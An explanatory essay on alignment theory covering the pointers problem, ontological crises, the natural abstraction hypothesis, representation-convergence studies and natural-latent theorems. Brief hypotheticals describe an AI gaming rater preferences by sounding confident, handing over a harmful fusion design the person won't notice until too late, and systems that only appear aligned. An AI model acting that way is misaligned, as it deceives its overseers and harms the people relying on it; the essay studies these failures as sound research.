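Some readers thought that the ghost example was too easy. They argued that an AI could do whatever would please ghosts if they existed, and that someone can want any ghosts to be happy without believing in them. Demski replied with a harder case, a belief system that justifies almost everything by its effect on ancestors who are still around to be happy or sad. If there are no such ancestors, nearly all of the believer's goals are about something that doesn't exist. Another reader agreed that one could construct such minds but wasn't very worried, since most of a person's values don't depend on any one variable.

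### What behaviour doesn't reveal

People's biases and mistakes make it hard for an AI to infer their values from their behaviour. Wentworth argued that even if people reasoned perfectly, their behaviour would leave their values badly underdetermined.

A short derivation in the comments shows why. Any utility function u over latent variables X can be replaced with its expected value given the agent's observations o and action a: u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, do(a)]. The new function depends only on observations and actions, and an agent that maximises it makes the same choices as one that maximises u, so no one can tell the two agents apart by watching what they do.

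For example, suppose Ana can write to a friend who has vanished and will never reply. The friend's happiness is worth 10 to her, and she thinks a letter would raise its probability from 40% to 60%. Writing is therefore worth 6 to her and not writing is worth 4. Ben doesn't care about the friend but enjoys writing letters, so writing is also worth 6 to him and not writing is worth 4. They behave identically, but to help Ana an AI should look for her friend, while to help Ben it should buy him paper.

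A reader suggested measuring how much people value strangers by their donations and similar choices. Wentworth answered that if someone could give a dollar to any one of many people, the choice would show whom the giver ranked first, but not how much the giver valued anyone else having the dollar. There may also be people whose happiness one can't affect, such as prisoners in North Korea.

Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions, instead of pictures of the results, doesn't help much either. People can't work out all the consequences of an action, and their models may be wrong about the ones they do consider. Sometimes the action won't fit their model at all, just as genetic engineering might not have fitted a premodern thinker's model of the world.

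### Whose model should the AI use?

If the AI uses the human's model, it inherits the human's mistakes and may predict the world badly, but if it uses its own, the variables the human cares about may not exist there. Improving the AI's model doesn't help, because those variables come from the human's model, which the AI's designers can't choose.

A reader suggested that an advanced AI would understand English well enough for people to identify the right concepts by describing them. The remaining problem would be to make the AI care about them. Wentworth replied that even if the right variables exist somewhere inside the AI, its builders need to know which ones they are or have another way of pointing to them. Suppose an AI wants a person to press a button, and the person promises to do so in return for a design for a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what the person means and still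 supply a design with harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button. The natural abstraction hypothesis addresses a separate question, whether AI systems share human concepts at all.

Demski thought the post explained the problem he had been writing about well, but he doubted that a general method for matching two models was the right solution. He thought the AI should start from the human's prior as well as the human's utility function. By "the human's prior" he meant the one people would endorse on reflection, since actual human beliefs are often irrational. His example was an AI that believes the moon is made of blue cheese. If the human doesn't trust that belief, they can't trust the AI's plans, even if the AI has their exact utility function. If the human does trust the AI's model, an AI that started from the human's prior would come to trust it too,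 so starting from that prior loses nothing. He thought the AI should also learn from people how to handle cases like ghosts, where something they value turns out not to exist, because people often face such decisions.

This made Wentworth more inclined to think that a solution should specify when a person would defer to the AI's model, and how to translate between that model and the person's. But he still expected a general method to work in most cases. For ghosts, it would report an error instead of returning a wrong match, whereas de Blanc's method can't report an error. He conceded that there was no obviously correct way to handle these errors.

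In January 2021 Demski wrote a follow-up because he thought people were confusing several related problems. Besides the mismatch of ontologies, he discussed people's limited ability to evaluate options, the difficulty of identifying values from evidence, and the need for "compressed pointers", which would let an AI aim at human goals before it knows much about them. He also returned to manipulation. The best proposal he had seen was to remove the manipulative causal pathways from the AI's model before it makes a decision, but he wasn't sure how anyone would identify them. So he still included the question of stability, which Wentworth had left out.

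Demski suggested that an AI should maximise values according to models that humans would judge to track what they care about. Wentworth liked this but thought one part of the problem was worse than Demski's account implied, because people probably never evaluate their utility functions and only compare options. If total utility is f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … + f(Xₙ) and a decision affects only X₃, the agent can compare the values of f(X₃) and ignore the other terms. An AI that extends human judgment therefore has to help people compare options that differ in many more ways than the ones they usually face.

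### Was it a new problem?

A critical reviewer on LessWrong called the question important "but not that novel" and very similar to de Blanc's. The reviewer was evidently Vanessa Kosoy, since the review refers to one of her articles as the reviewer's own. De Blanc used a different kind of model and considered one agent that changes its ontology, while Wentworth considered translation from a user to an AI.

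Her main criticism was that the human in Wentworth's account has a fixed model, whereas real people learn. She thought a person's model should be seen as a prior over many possible worlds. This makes it less strange for values to depend on a wrong model, but it does not explain how the same values apply to every world in the prior.

She sketched an answer that starts from an "ontological model", which has states and rewards but only partly specifies how the states change. For example, it might include a neighbour who can be happy or sad, with few details about what causes either. Every hypothesis the agent considers is a more detailed version of this model, with a map ι from its states back to the original ones. A hypothesis that describes the neighbour as a collection of cells must include a rule for which arrangements of cells count as happy. The reward for a detailed state is the reward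 for the state it maps to, so the agent can learn how the world works while its values stay the same.

This combines a value function with a map back to an old ontology, as de Blanc did. But here each hypothesis comes with its own map, so the agent never has to find one after a crisis. However, the ontological model can never change, and the agent can't consider any world that doesn't translate into it. Kosoy's earlier article, *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, had also avoided the translation problem through its choice of reward functions. The article points out that an agent can't learn anything about rewards it can't perceive without some assumptions about them.

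Kosoy agreed with Demski that the AI should use the human's prior, but asked how an AI with that prior could do better than a human who already acts nearly as well as the prior allows. She answered that the AI can have other ways of observing and acting, including access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses. She left open how much such an agent could learn when several hypotheses fit all its observations equally well.

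### Does the problem need an embedded agent?

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth gives his agent a full Cartesian boundary "so we don't need to worry about embeddedness and all that", and he uses this agent to state what he considers the main barrier to alignment. In 2019, he had postponed only self-reference and the harder forms of self-improvement.

A reader of the 2018 list had already wondered why ontological crises came under embedded world-models, since a Cartesian agent seemed able to have them too. The corridor example supports this doubt. De Blanc assumes a fixed set of sensor and motor symbols, the agent's memory is not part of the corridor it models, and the agent can store all five squares. It still has to work out what its old goal means in its new model. The crisis doesn't depend on a failure of realizability either, because the new model could be exactly right.

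Some embeddedness remains in Wentworth's setup, though. He assumes the AI can't read the human's model directly and sees only the human's behaviour and perhaps "a low-level system in which the agent is embedded", which in practice would be a brain. So the AI has to find the human's latent variables in the physical world before it can translate them.

One reader thought that the lack of a Cartesian boundary changed the problem. The reader argued that an agent outside the world could define its values as whatever its own mind specified, but human values have to be inferred from a physical body, and different descriptions of that body may imply different values. Wentworth didn't see why this should matter. He compared the human to a robot he had programmed with a utility function. One could attribute different goals to its circuits and to its code, but "the utility function I hard-coded into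 the robot" would still refer to one particular thing. He added that saying exactly what the phrase refers to would be another case of the pointers problem. But the comparison seems to favour his side, because someone wrote down the robot's utility function in advance, which nobody did for a human's values.

The pointers problem connects to embeddedness most strongly through the agent's size. Wentworth made this connection himself when he reviewed his post for LessWrong's *2020 Review*, explaining that the post builds on two ideas for modelling embedded agents that he had never written up separately. The first is a "lazy" world-model. A short computer program can define an infinite list and calculate only the entries requested. In the same way, an agent can store a compact rule that generates a model of a world bigger than itself, and work out only the variables relevant to a given question.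 The second is lazy utility, which means comparing options without adding up the value of the whole world. This is how someone can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about them.

The post also grew out of work on embedded agency. In the second half of 2020, Wentworth was looking for real-world versions of the embedded agency and alignment problems, and he tried the economic theory of the firm because companies are arguably embedded agents. He noticed that people sometimes can't tell, even in hindsight, who made a mistake. This led him to think that people may never learn whether their values were satisfied.

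But only part of the pointers problem depends on the agent's size. An agent with unlimited memory and computing power wouldn't need a lazy model and could consider every stranger. It still couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video. Even with room to keep track of the atoms, it might still care about trees, and the AI trying to help it might have no variable for "tree". Wentworth writes that the difficulty "isn't just a limited processing problem".

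A small embedded agent can also avoid the problem if its only goal is a certain reading on its own sensor. So embeddedness is neither necessary nor sufficient for the pointers problem, though it makes the problem much harder to avoid. A small agent has to think in terms of trees and people, and if it cares about those things, its goals depend on concepts that may be missing from a better theory or another mind. Demski and Garrabrant therefore had good reason to put ontological crises on their list. But knowing that an agent is embedded does little to resolve a crisis, because the agent still needs a translation between two models, as a Cartesian agent would.

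## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis claim, and what supports it?

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* claims that many kinds of mind in the same environment converge on roughly the same abstractions, including most everyday human concepts. Wentworth relied on it when he wrote that even an alien could notice the pattern behind the word "tree". Shared concepts would make it much easier to translate between two models. The hypothesis grew out of a change Wentworth made in 2020 to his definition of abstraction.

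### Information at a distance

Wentworth's first definition was based on which queries a map can answer, but anything could count as a map if the queries were chosen to suit it. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, from early 2020, he focused instead on which information about a system matters far away from it. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points, because at that distance only each star's total mass and centre of mass make a difference. Someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles part without knowing the route through the Bay Area, as long as they know which highway they will take and roughly when they will arrive.

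*Public Static* contains a formal version. Let X be the details of a system and Y anything far away. Noisy variables between them wipe out most of the detail in X. A summary f(X) is good enough if P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), meaning that someone who knows the summary can't predict Y any better by learning the rest of X.

Suppose X is the position and velocity of every molecule of a gas in a box, and Y is the state of the gas a minute later. X and Y are separated by time, which works like distance in space here. Wentworth estimates that when hard balls bounce off each other, each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's direction. An error of a billionth of a radian grows to a radian after about 30 collisions, and a molecule of air goes through that many in a few billionths of a second. But collisions don't change the number of molecules or their total energy, and the volume of the box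 stays the same. These three numbers are almost all that an observer can predict about Y from measurements of X, and they are enough to work out the gas's temperature and pressure.

This argument assumes that the observer's measurements aren't perfect. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), host Daniel Filan asked why anyone in a deterministic universe should be uncertain at all. Wentworth gave essentially the 2018 argument that an agent can't fit a complete model of the world inside its head.

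The new definition makes abstractions facts about the environment rather than choices the agent makes. In the gas, collisions destroy most of the information, whatever the observer wants to know. Someone who cares only about where one molecule will be in a minute can't find out, whichever summary they use.

The choice of what counts as "far away" still matters. Filan imagined a house whose antennas broadcast *The Simpsons* in one direction and the residents' heart rates in another. Wentworth agreed that different information would then matter in different places. He therefore calls a concept natural only if it doesn't depend too much on the exact meaning of "far away". A natural concept can still depend on what else exists. Most of a tree's DNA sequence carries information about distant things while there are many related trees, but it wouldn't if the Earth were destroyed except for that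 one tree.

Because the definition relies on probability and noise, it also doesn't cover mathematical concepts such as groups, which Wentworth considers clearly natural. He expected a more general version to include them.

### Three claims

In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (April 2021), Wentworth announced a project to test the idea and divided it into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away.
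- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of other minds learn and use roughly the same summaries.

As he phrased them, human-compatibility and convergence both depend on the summaries existing. Otherwise, one claim can be true while another is false. For example, star signs sort people by birth date and predict very little else about them, yet people have used them for thousands of years. If most human concepts were like this, the world would still have good summaries, but people wouldn't be using them.

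People could also use the good summaries while other minds didn't. Wentworth noted on AXRP that a system can behave optimally while encrypting its inputs and decrypting its outputs. A big enough computer might track every atom and never need the concept "tree". AI systems might converge with each other on summaries that no human uses. Minds could also share concepts that aren't good summaries of anything, if they had all learned them from the same books.

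The main argument for abstractability is that science works. In principle, billions of things could affect the speed of a sled, including the phase of the moon, but controlling about a dozen of them gives consistent results. Wentworth argues in a set of slides that something like this must be true quite often for science to work as it does. A reader of the 2021 post objected that the social sciences are a notable exception and may be the better guide to human values. A related objection is that science mostly studies the systems on which it has succeeded.

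Wentworth supports the human-compatibility claim by pointing to how quickly children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits each, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into apples and everything else. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining ways, so a learner who considered them all equally likely would need about 2^1,000,000 examples. A baby needs one or two. The baby must therefore start with a short list of likely meanings, and Wentworth thinks natural abstractions supply it. But the list could also come from the human brain. Babies learn words from people with brains like their own, so their success shows that people divide up the world in a shared way, but not that an AI would do the same.

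Wentworth planned to run detailed simulations of physical systems, calculate which information matters at a distance, and check whether there is little of it and whether people recognise it. He would then train various learning systems in the same simulations to see whether they learned the same abstractions. He hoped this would lead to theorems about which systems learn which abstractions, and eventually to a tool, like a thermometer, for measuring abstractions in the real world. When Filan asked a year later which agents the hypothesis applies to, Wentworth said the mathematics didn't cover that yet.

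### "Alignment By Default"

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth argued that an AI's builders would have much less to do if the AI learned what people value as another natural abstraction. He published it three months before his post on the pointers problem.

He starts with a simulation that tracks every molecule of some people. It can predict everything they do, so in a sense it contains their values, but nobody could easily say where. The same is true of the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks trained only to predict often contain something simple that responds to trees, such as a single neuron or a direction in the space of neuron activity.

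Wentworth explains that a real network, unlike the simulation, can't carry all the details through its calculations, so it keeps the information that is relevant to things far away. "Human" should be a natural abstraction for the same reason as "tree", and he expects people to have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple internal representation of human values.

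The AI would still have to act on those values. Suppose people rate its answers and slightly favour ones that sound confident. If the ratings are few and noisy, the AI may predict them best by using the concept it already has of what people want. With many careful ratings, it could predict them better by learning that raters favour confidence, and would then aim to sound confident. If the ratings are very poor, the AI might not connect them to human values at all. The ratings therefore have to be good enough to point the AI to the right concept, but not so good that it learns the raters' mistakes, and Wentworth warned that there may be no such range.

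He put the chance of success at this step at 10–20%, assuming the AI had the simple representation. That gave the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term, and he thought perhaps half that in the long term. He thought the most likely failure was that people would try many systems and keep those that only appeared to do what they wanted. An AI that really had the right values could help design its successors without passing on a small error that grew with each generation, but nobody could be sure the method had worked.

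The move from "tree" to "human values" is the weakest part of the argument. Values are properties of people rather than objects in their own right, and Wentworth said much of his uncertainty was about how to treat such properties. On the AXRP podcast he relied on the more modest claim that people care about things like windows and trees rather than quantum fields. A theory of abstraction would then greatly narrow the search for human values, even if the values themselves weren't a natural abstraction.

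### Do neural networks converge?

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from outside the agenda. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks with different training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a directory entry on the agenda, nevertheless lists the paper among the agenda's outputs.

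A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation*, which places the input at a point in a space of many dimensions. Two networks can use entirely different numbers and still place the same inputs close together. Huh and colleagues therefore listed a given input's nearest neighbours in each network and counted how many appeared on both lists.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker models differed more from one another. The paper then compared vision models that were shown pictures from Wikipedia with language models that were given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that the vision models also represented as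 similar.

The highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two shared neighbours in lists of ten. If the dataset has 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would share 0.1 neighbours on average, so the agreement is far above chance, but most neighbours still don't match. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the score, which suggests that part of the gap comes from information missing from the captions.

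Huh and colleagues proposed three causes for the agreement between networks' representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better at finding the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. Wentworth's explanation is somewhat different. He expects abstraction because real systems have limited capacity, while Huh and colleagues expect more agreement as capacity grows. Both could be true of today's networks, which are huge but far too small to track atoms. The two explanations might give different predictions for a machine so large that it didn't need summaries.

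Huh and colleagues also proved a convergence result for an idealised world made of separate events. Their learners are trained to tell which observations tend to occur close together in time. Such a learner ends up measuring the similarity of two observations a and b, up to a constant, by

log [P(a | b) / P(a)],

where P(a | b) is the probability of observing a near b, and P(a) is its probability overall. If lightning is present 1% of the time but 50% of the time near thunder, the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm about 3.9. A learner with only pictures and another with only words would both arrive at this number, so they would agree about similarity without ever sharing data.

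The proof assumes that the world is smooth enough for the learner to represent these similarities exactly, that the learner has enough data, and that it finds the best solution. It also requires each event to have exactly one picture and one description, with no information lost in either. Huh and colleagues recognise that this is unrealistic, since no picture fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". This requirement also makes the result a poor proof of Wentworth's hypothesis, in which abstractions exist because noise destroys information on its way to the observer.

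*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) uses a theorem to argue that networks can converge on a representation that matches reality as long as their tasks together cover all the dimensions of the underlying data. For example, a robot that only has to report how far east it is doesn't need to represent how far north it is. The paper also suggests that limits on energy may help convergence by removing irrelevant activity, whereas Huh and colleagues had suggested that such limits could make specialised systems diverge. The requirement that tasks cover every dimension matters for alignment, because an AI could represent the parts of the world its tasks depend on very well and still miss things that people care about.

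### The 2026 re-tests

Some of the agreement between networks came from how it was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons bigger networks can look more alike without being more alike. Many similarity scores rise when representations have more dimensions relative to the number of samples, even if the representations are pure noise. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper networks allow more comparisons (900 for two networks with 30 layers each), which makes a high score by chance more likely.

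To correct for both, they shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions. They repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, on many shuffled versions, and counted only similarity above what nearly all of those versions reached. They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures and following the design of the 2024 experiment.

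The table gives the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's ability, before and after the correction. The first two measures compare the arrangement of all the points, and the other two compare neighbours.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (overall arrangement) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (overall arrangement) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
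| CKNNA (neighbours) | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Better language models match vision models more closely in which things they place near each other, but there is little evidence that the overall arrangements converge. Even among neighbours, the actual distances didn't match. Gröger and colleagues found a similar pattern with video, though only for the larger video models. They describe their result as an "Aristotelian" refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

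*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) disputes part of this. It reports that relations among the data also converge at the scale of the whole dataset, not just within small neighbourhoods, but that convergence weakens at both scales as the test requires closer agreement on distances. The two studies therefore agree that networks increasingly share relations such as "a dog is closer to a wolf than to a chair" more than they share exact distances.

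Shared neighbours give some support to the claim of convergence, and it probably matters little for the hypothesis if distances differ. But two systems can share neighbours without sharing concepts. For example, two naturalists may both place whales next to dolphins, even if one calls them fish and the other calls them mammals. The comparisons also don't test abstractability, since none of them measures which information about a physical system matters far away from it.

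Most of these networks don't act on the world either. The models that matter most for an embedded agent are those that predict the results of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) observes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in them.

### Would they converge without human data?

Most pictures on the internet show things that people chose to photograph, and captions name what people notice. Networks trained on this data might agree because they learned from the same culture, not because the world has only one good set of abstractions. Huh and colleagues raise a related worry, that researchers may be causing the convergence themselves because they often try to build AI systems that think like people. Their results give the objection some support. CLIP models, which learn from images together with text, matched language models better than other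 vision models did, and the match weakened after further training to classify images.

The best reply is that vision models trained without any text also come to resemble language models. Huh and colleagues also calculated how often colours occur together in photographs, and separately examined language models trained only on text. Both analyses gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive. This makes it unlikely that the networks just copied each other's labels. But people took the photographs, with cameras designed for human eyes, so the data still aren't independent of human perception.

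A reader of the 2021 post considered the strong form of the hypothesis "pretty much false", because cultures and academic fields use different concepts, but was still optimistic about the research and thought that human data might help. Training a system to predict English captions encourages it to learn the concepts of English speakers. This may be enough for someone who only wants today's AI systems to understand people. But it wouldn't show that the environment determines the concepts, and a system that learned mostly from its own experiments might not share ours. Wentworth's plan to train learners in simulated environments with known abstractions would test the environment's role much more directly than comparing networks trained on the internet.

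### Do love and humour depend on the mind?

Some concepts may depend on the mind that has them. Another reader found it plausible that people's concept of a tree comes mostly from trees, but thought that their concept of justice also depends on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. The same could be true of love or humour. A mind without parents, rivals or embarrassment might never find the pattern behind a joke, even if it studied the physical world carefully.

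The same comments give an example from navigation. Traditional Polynesian sailors keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this, and some thought the island was a refuge for emergencies, even though the island sometimes didn't exist. The navigators found Western maps just as hard to understand. Both groups had human brains and crossed the same kind of sea, but they had different tools and methods.

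Wentworth accepts that a mind's needs affect which abstractions it uses. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are roughly *discrete*, meaning that no two are almost the same. If two people have an intuitive concept of snow, they have the same one, and a few examples are enough to show which concept a word refers to. Different minds would then choose from the same stock of concepts. This fits the Polynesian example, since the anthropologists eventually worked out what the navigators meant, but it is weaker than saying that an AI will think in human concepts without anyone teaching it.

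Another reply, for love and humour, is that people act on these concepts, so anything that predicts people has to take account of them. One reader observed that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural if influential agents use it, and Wentworth agreed. An AI could notice how humour affects people's behaviour without finding anything funny. However, it could predict when audiences will laugh in ordinary cases without having their concept of humour, and so be wrong about a new kind of joke.

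The reader who contrasted trees with justice also asked what happens when even the best summary is too big for the mind that needs it. Compressing a file without losing anything doesn't depend on what the user wants from it. Making it any smaller means leaving something out, and the choice of what to leave out depends on the user's goals, so a doctor and a portrait painter would omit different details of the same face.

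Wentworth replied that a mind can refer to a summary without storing it. People can think and talk about the DNA that trees have in common without knowing the sequence. They can also learn new facts about a concept without replacing it, as they did with trees when they discovered that wood is made of cells. This explains how two minds can mean the same thing by "tree", but a mind still has to predict from the information it holds. If a small agent has to discard some of the information that is relevant far away, its goals help decide what it keeps, as the choice of queries did in Wentworth's first definition.

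## When can one agent's concepts be translated into another's?

Children's word-learning and the similarities between neural networks suggest that minds often share concepts, but they don't guarantee that any particular concept is shared. Wentworth looked for such a guarantee in mathematics. His first results, from 2021, concern information that survives over long distances. Critics argued in 2023 that these results fell well short of the natural abstraction hypothesis and were of little use for finite systems. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves an exact condition under which one agent can be sure that its latent variables have a translation in another agent's model.

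### The Telephone Theorem

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth treats the whole world as a game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and it usually comes out garbled. For example, a toaster's heat reaches a thermometer across the room through many layers of air. Each layer has to be a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that any influence from one side to the other must pass through.

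The original message is M₀, and the layers are M₁, M₂ and so on. The *mutual information* I(M₀; Mₙ) measures, in bits, how much information layer n contains about the message. It can't rise from one layer to the next, because each layer gets all its information about the message from the layer before. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Once it is close to that limit, each further layer loses almost nothing. Over a long enough sequence of layers, information about the message therefore either passes almost perfectly from each layer to the next or disappears.

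For example, suppose each player passes on two yes-or-no answers, always copying the first correctly but getting the second wrong 10% of the time. The first listener has 1.53 of the original 2 bits, and the tenth has 1.01, nearly all of it from the first answer.

Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the probabilities that someone who sees Mₙ, the message at layer n, would give to each possible original message. In the limit of large n, fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁). Wentworth calls this kind of equality a deterministic constraint. The energy of a gas in a closed box obeys such a constraint, and he concluded that most human abstractions are estimates of quantities like this energy.

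The equality may hold only in the limit. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Suppose each cut adds an independent error of about 1 centimetre. The average length changes a little with each generation, but the changes tend to shrink because more errors cancel out as the number of pieces doubles. By the tenth generation, the change is about 0.03 centimetres. Even after endless generations, the average is as good a guide to the original length as a single piece cut to match it.

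One reader called the mathematics "pretty tautological". The probabilities fₙ(Mₙ) are by definition enough to predict the message, and the rest of the theorem amounts to the observation that information can't keep being lost forever. Wentworth needed a way to find quantities like temperature or volume in an unfamiliar system, and the reader had no idea how to do that.

Another reader objected that people can recover lost information, such as by asking a speaker to repeat something. But if the speaker still remembers it, a proper Markov blanket has to include the speaker's memory, so the information was never lost. The objection still shows how hard it can be to find the layers in anything other than a simple physical system.

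### The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois result

Even if only a summary survives, it could still be huge or hard to work with. Wentworth hoped to narrow down its form by generalising the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a result in statistics from the 1930s.

The original theorem is about estimating an unknown quantity Θ from repeated independent measurements. A *sufficient statistic* is a summary that is as useful for this purpose as the full data. If the measurements follow a bell curve, for example, their mean and variance are enough, no matter how many measurements there are. Under some technical conditions, a summary of fixed size exists only if the probabilities have the *exponential family* form

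P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( f(Θ) · Σᵢ g(xᵢ) ) · Πᵢ h(xᵢ).

Here Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the data affect the estimate only through the sum of the g(xᵢ). For a bell curve, g(x) is the pair (x, x²).

The formula reflects how evidence adds up. Each measurement adds its own term to the log odds between any two values of Θ. If a few numbers can record the total for any number of measurements, then the terms can differ in only a few ways.

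Wentworth's version lets each variable depend directly on a few others, as in physical systems where only neighbours interact, rather than requiring independent measurements. If a summary of D numbers exists, fewer than k²D variables can depart from the exponential form, where k is the size of the largest Markov blanket of any variable. In a circuit of simple logic gates, k can be as low as 6, so a summary of ten numbers allows fewer than 360 exceptions, perhaps among millions of variables.

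This would make abstractions much easier to represent on a computer, but the theorem assumes that a small summary exists. One reader asked what "small" means, since interleaving digits can pack any list of numbers into a single number. The theorem therefore needs conditions that exclude such encodings. Wentworth later tried to prove that the information that survives in a large system always has the exponential form, but his proof was wrong. By 2023 he thought there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was false.

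### The critiques of 2023

By then Wentworth had a second way of describing abstractions. In a 2022 post on what makes “pencil” a good abstraction, he argued that a good abstraction is highly redundant, meaning that one can learn it from many places. For example, almost any patch of a turning gear shows how fast the gear is turning. Someone who knows that speed can learn nothing more about the atoms in one patch from the rattling of the atoms in a distant patch.

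To isolate redundant information, Wentworth imagined discarding the value of one variable at a time and drawing a new one from its probability distribution given the values of all the others. Any information that remains after many rounds must have been present in more than one variable.

This test is too strict for finite systems. Suppose two thermometers each read "hot" or "cold" with equal probability and agree 99% of the time. Each new draw has a 1% chance of differing from the other thermometer's reading. After 300 draws, the readings carry almost no information about the original ones, even though either original reading was a very good predictor of the other.

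One critic, who had independently developed the same idea at MIRI, ran into this limitation when he tried to apply Wentworth's theorem to the concept of a window. The theorem required infinitely many variables, and he objected that "There are only finitely many windows!" He shared the hope behind the research and thought that even a superintelligence would probably describe a gas by its energy or something equivalent, unless it could simulate the whole gas perfectly. But he already understood cases that simple. He wanted to know what happens to the argument under less ideal conditions, and he couldn't work that out from the mathematics.

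Three other researchers published a longer critique in the same month, March 2023. They had discussed the agenda with Wentworth and expanded his sketches of the two theorems above into full proofs. They pointed out that the Telephone Theorem doesn't limit the size of a summary, since it holds even if every layer preserves all the information. Wentworth had treated the existence of small summaries as more or less proven, and he conceded that he had been overexcited.

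They also argued that most useful concepts apply over limited distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distances doesn't cover it.

Their most basic objection was that the definitions depend on how one divides up the system. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of a certain point. Either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But if one describes the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the redundancy disappears, because the distance reveals nothing about the side. Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which gives a strong reason to divide the world into regions of space and time. The critics weren't fully convinced, because physicists often find the centre of mass more useful.

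The critics also noted that the theorems ignore how hard it is to decode information, a point a reader had already made with the example of an encrypted map. Two years after Wentworth announced his project to test the hypothesis, he hadn't published any major experiments. He had tried and failed to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world. An attempt with an image-generating network had gone better, but he hadn't written it up.

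Wentworth agreed with much of this. He said he had kept his proofs informal because he didn't yet know the right way to handle finite systems, which were harder than he had expected. The theorems therefore did not prove abstractability, human-compatibility or convergence.

### Two agents with the same predictions

In a post from late 2023, also titled *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell presented a new framework that they said handled approximation well, which had been "a major piece missing previously". Their 2025 paper applies it to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but explain them differently. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had popularised this problem, in which two theories agree about everything observable but have very different contents.

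Alice and Bob both predict two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the states of two distant parts of a gas. They agree on the probability of every combination of values. Alice's model has a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob's has Λᴮ. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, so that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out the value of hers.

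The answer depends on two conditions. *Mediation* means that the latent accounts for everything the observables have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

*Redundancy* means that one can work out the latent from either observable alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. In the approximate version, the mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information the observables still share once one knows the latent. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), where H is *entropy*, the remaining uncertainty in bits.

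Suppose a machine tosses a coin to choose between red and blue, prints two cards, X₁ and X₂, in that colour, and stamps each with its own random digit from 0 to 9. The colour satisfies redundancy because either card shows it. It also satisfies mediation because, once the colour is known, seeing one card gives no further information about the other. The colour is therefore an exact natural latent. The digit on the first card isn't a natural latent, because the second card doesn't show it.

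### Why the translation exists

The paper's first theorem is called "mediator determines redund". If a latent Λ satisfies mediation and another latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′.

To see why, suppose someone knows Λ but is still unsure about Λ′. They could learn Λ′ by observing X₁, which determines it. Because X₂ also determines Λ′, this would tell them something new about X₂. But Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, so once they know Λ, observing X₁ can't tell them anything more about X₂. This is a contradiction, so anyone who knows Λ must also know Λ′.

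The same reasoning gives a limit for the approximate case:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

If Alice's latent is natural, it satisfies redundancy, so Bob's latent determines hers as long as his satisfies mediation. In the card example, Alice might think only about the colour, while Bob keeps track of the whole first card. Bob can then work out the colour from his latent, but Alice can't work out the card's digit from hers, so the translation goes only one way. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

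Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It satisfies mediation trivially, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. Alice's latent translates into that one only if it is a function of X₁. Bob could equally well use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

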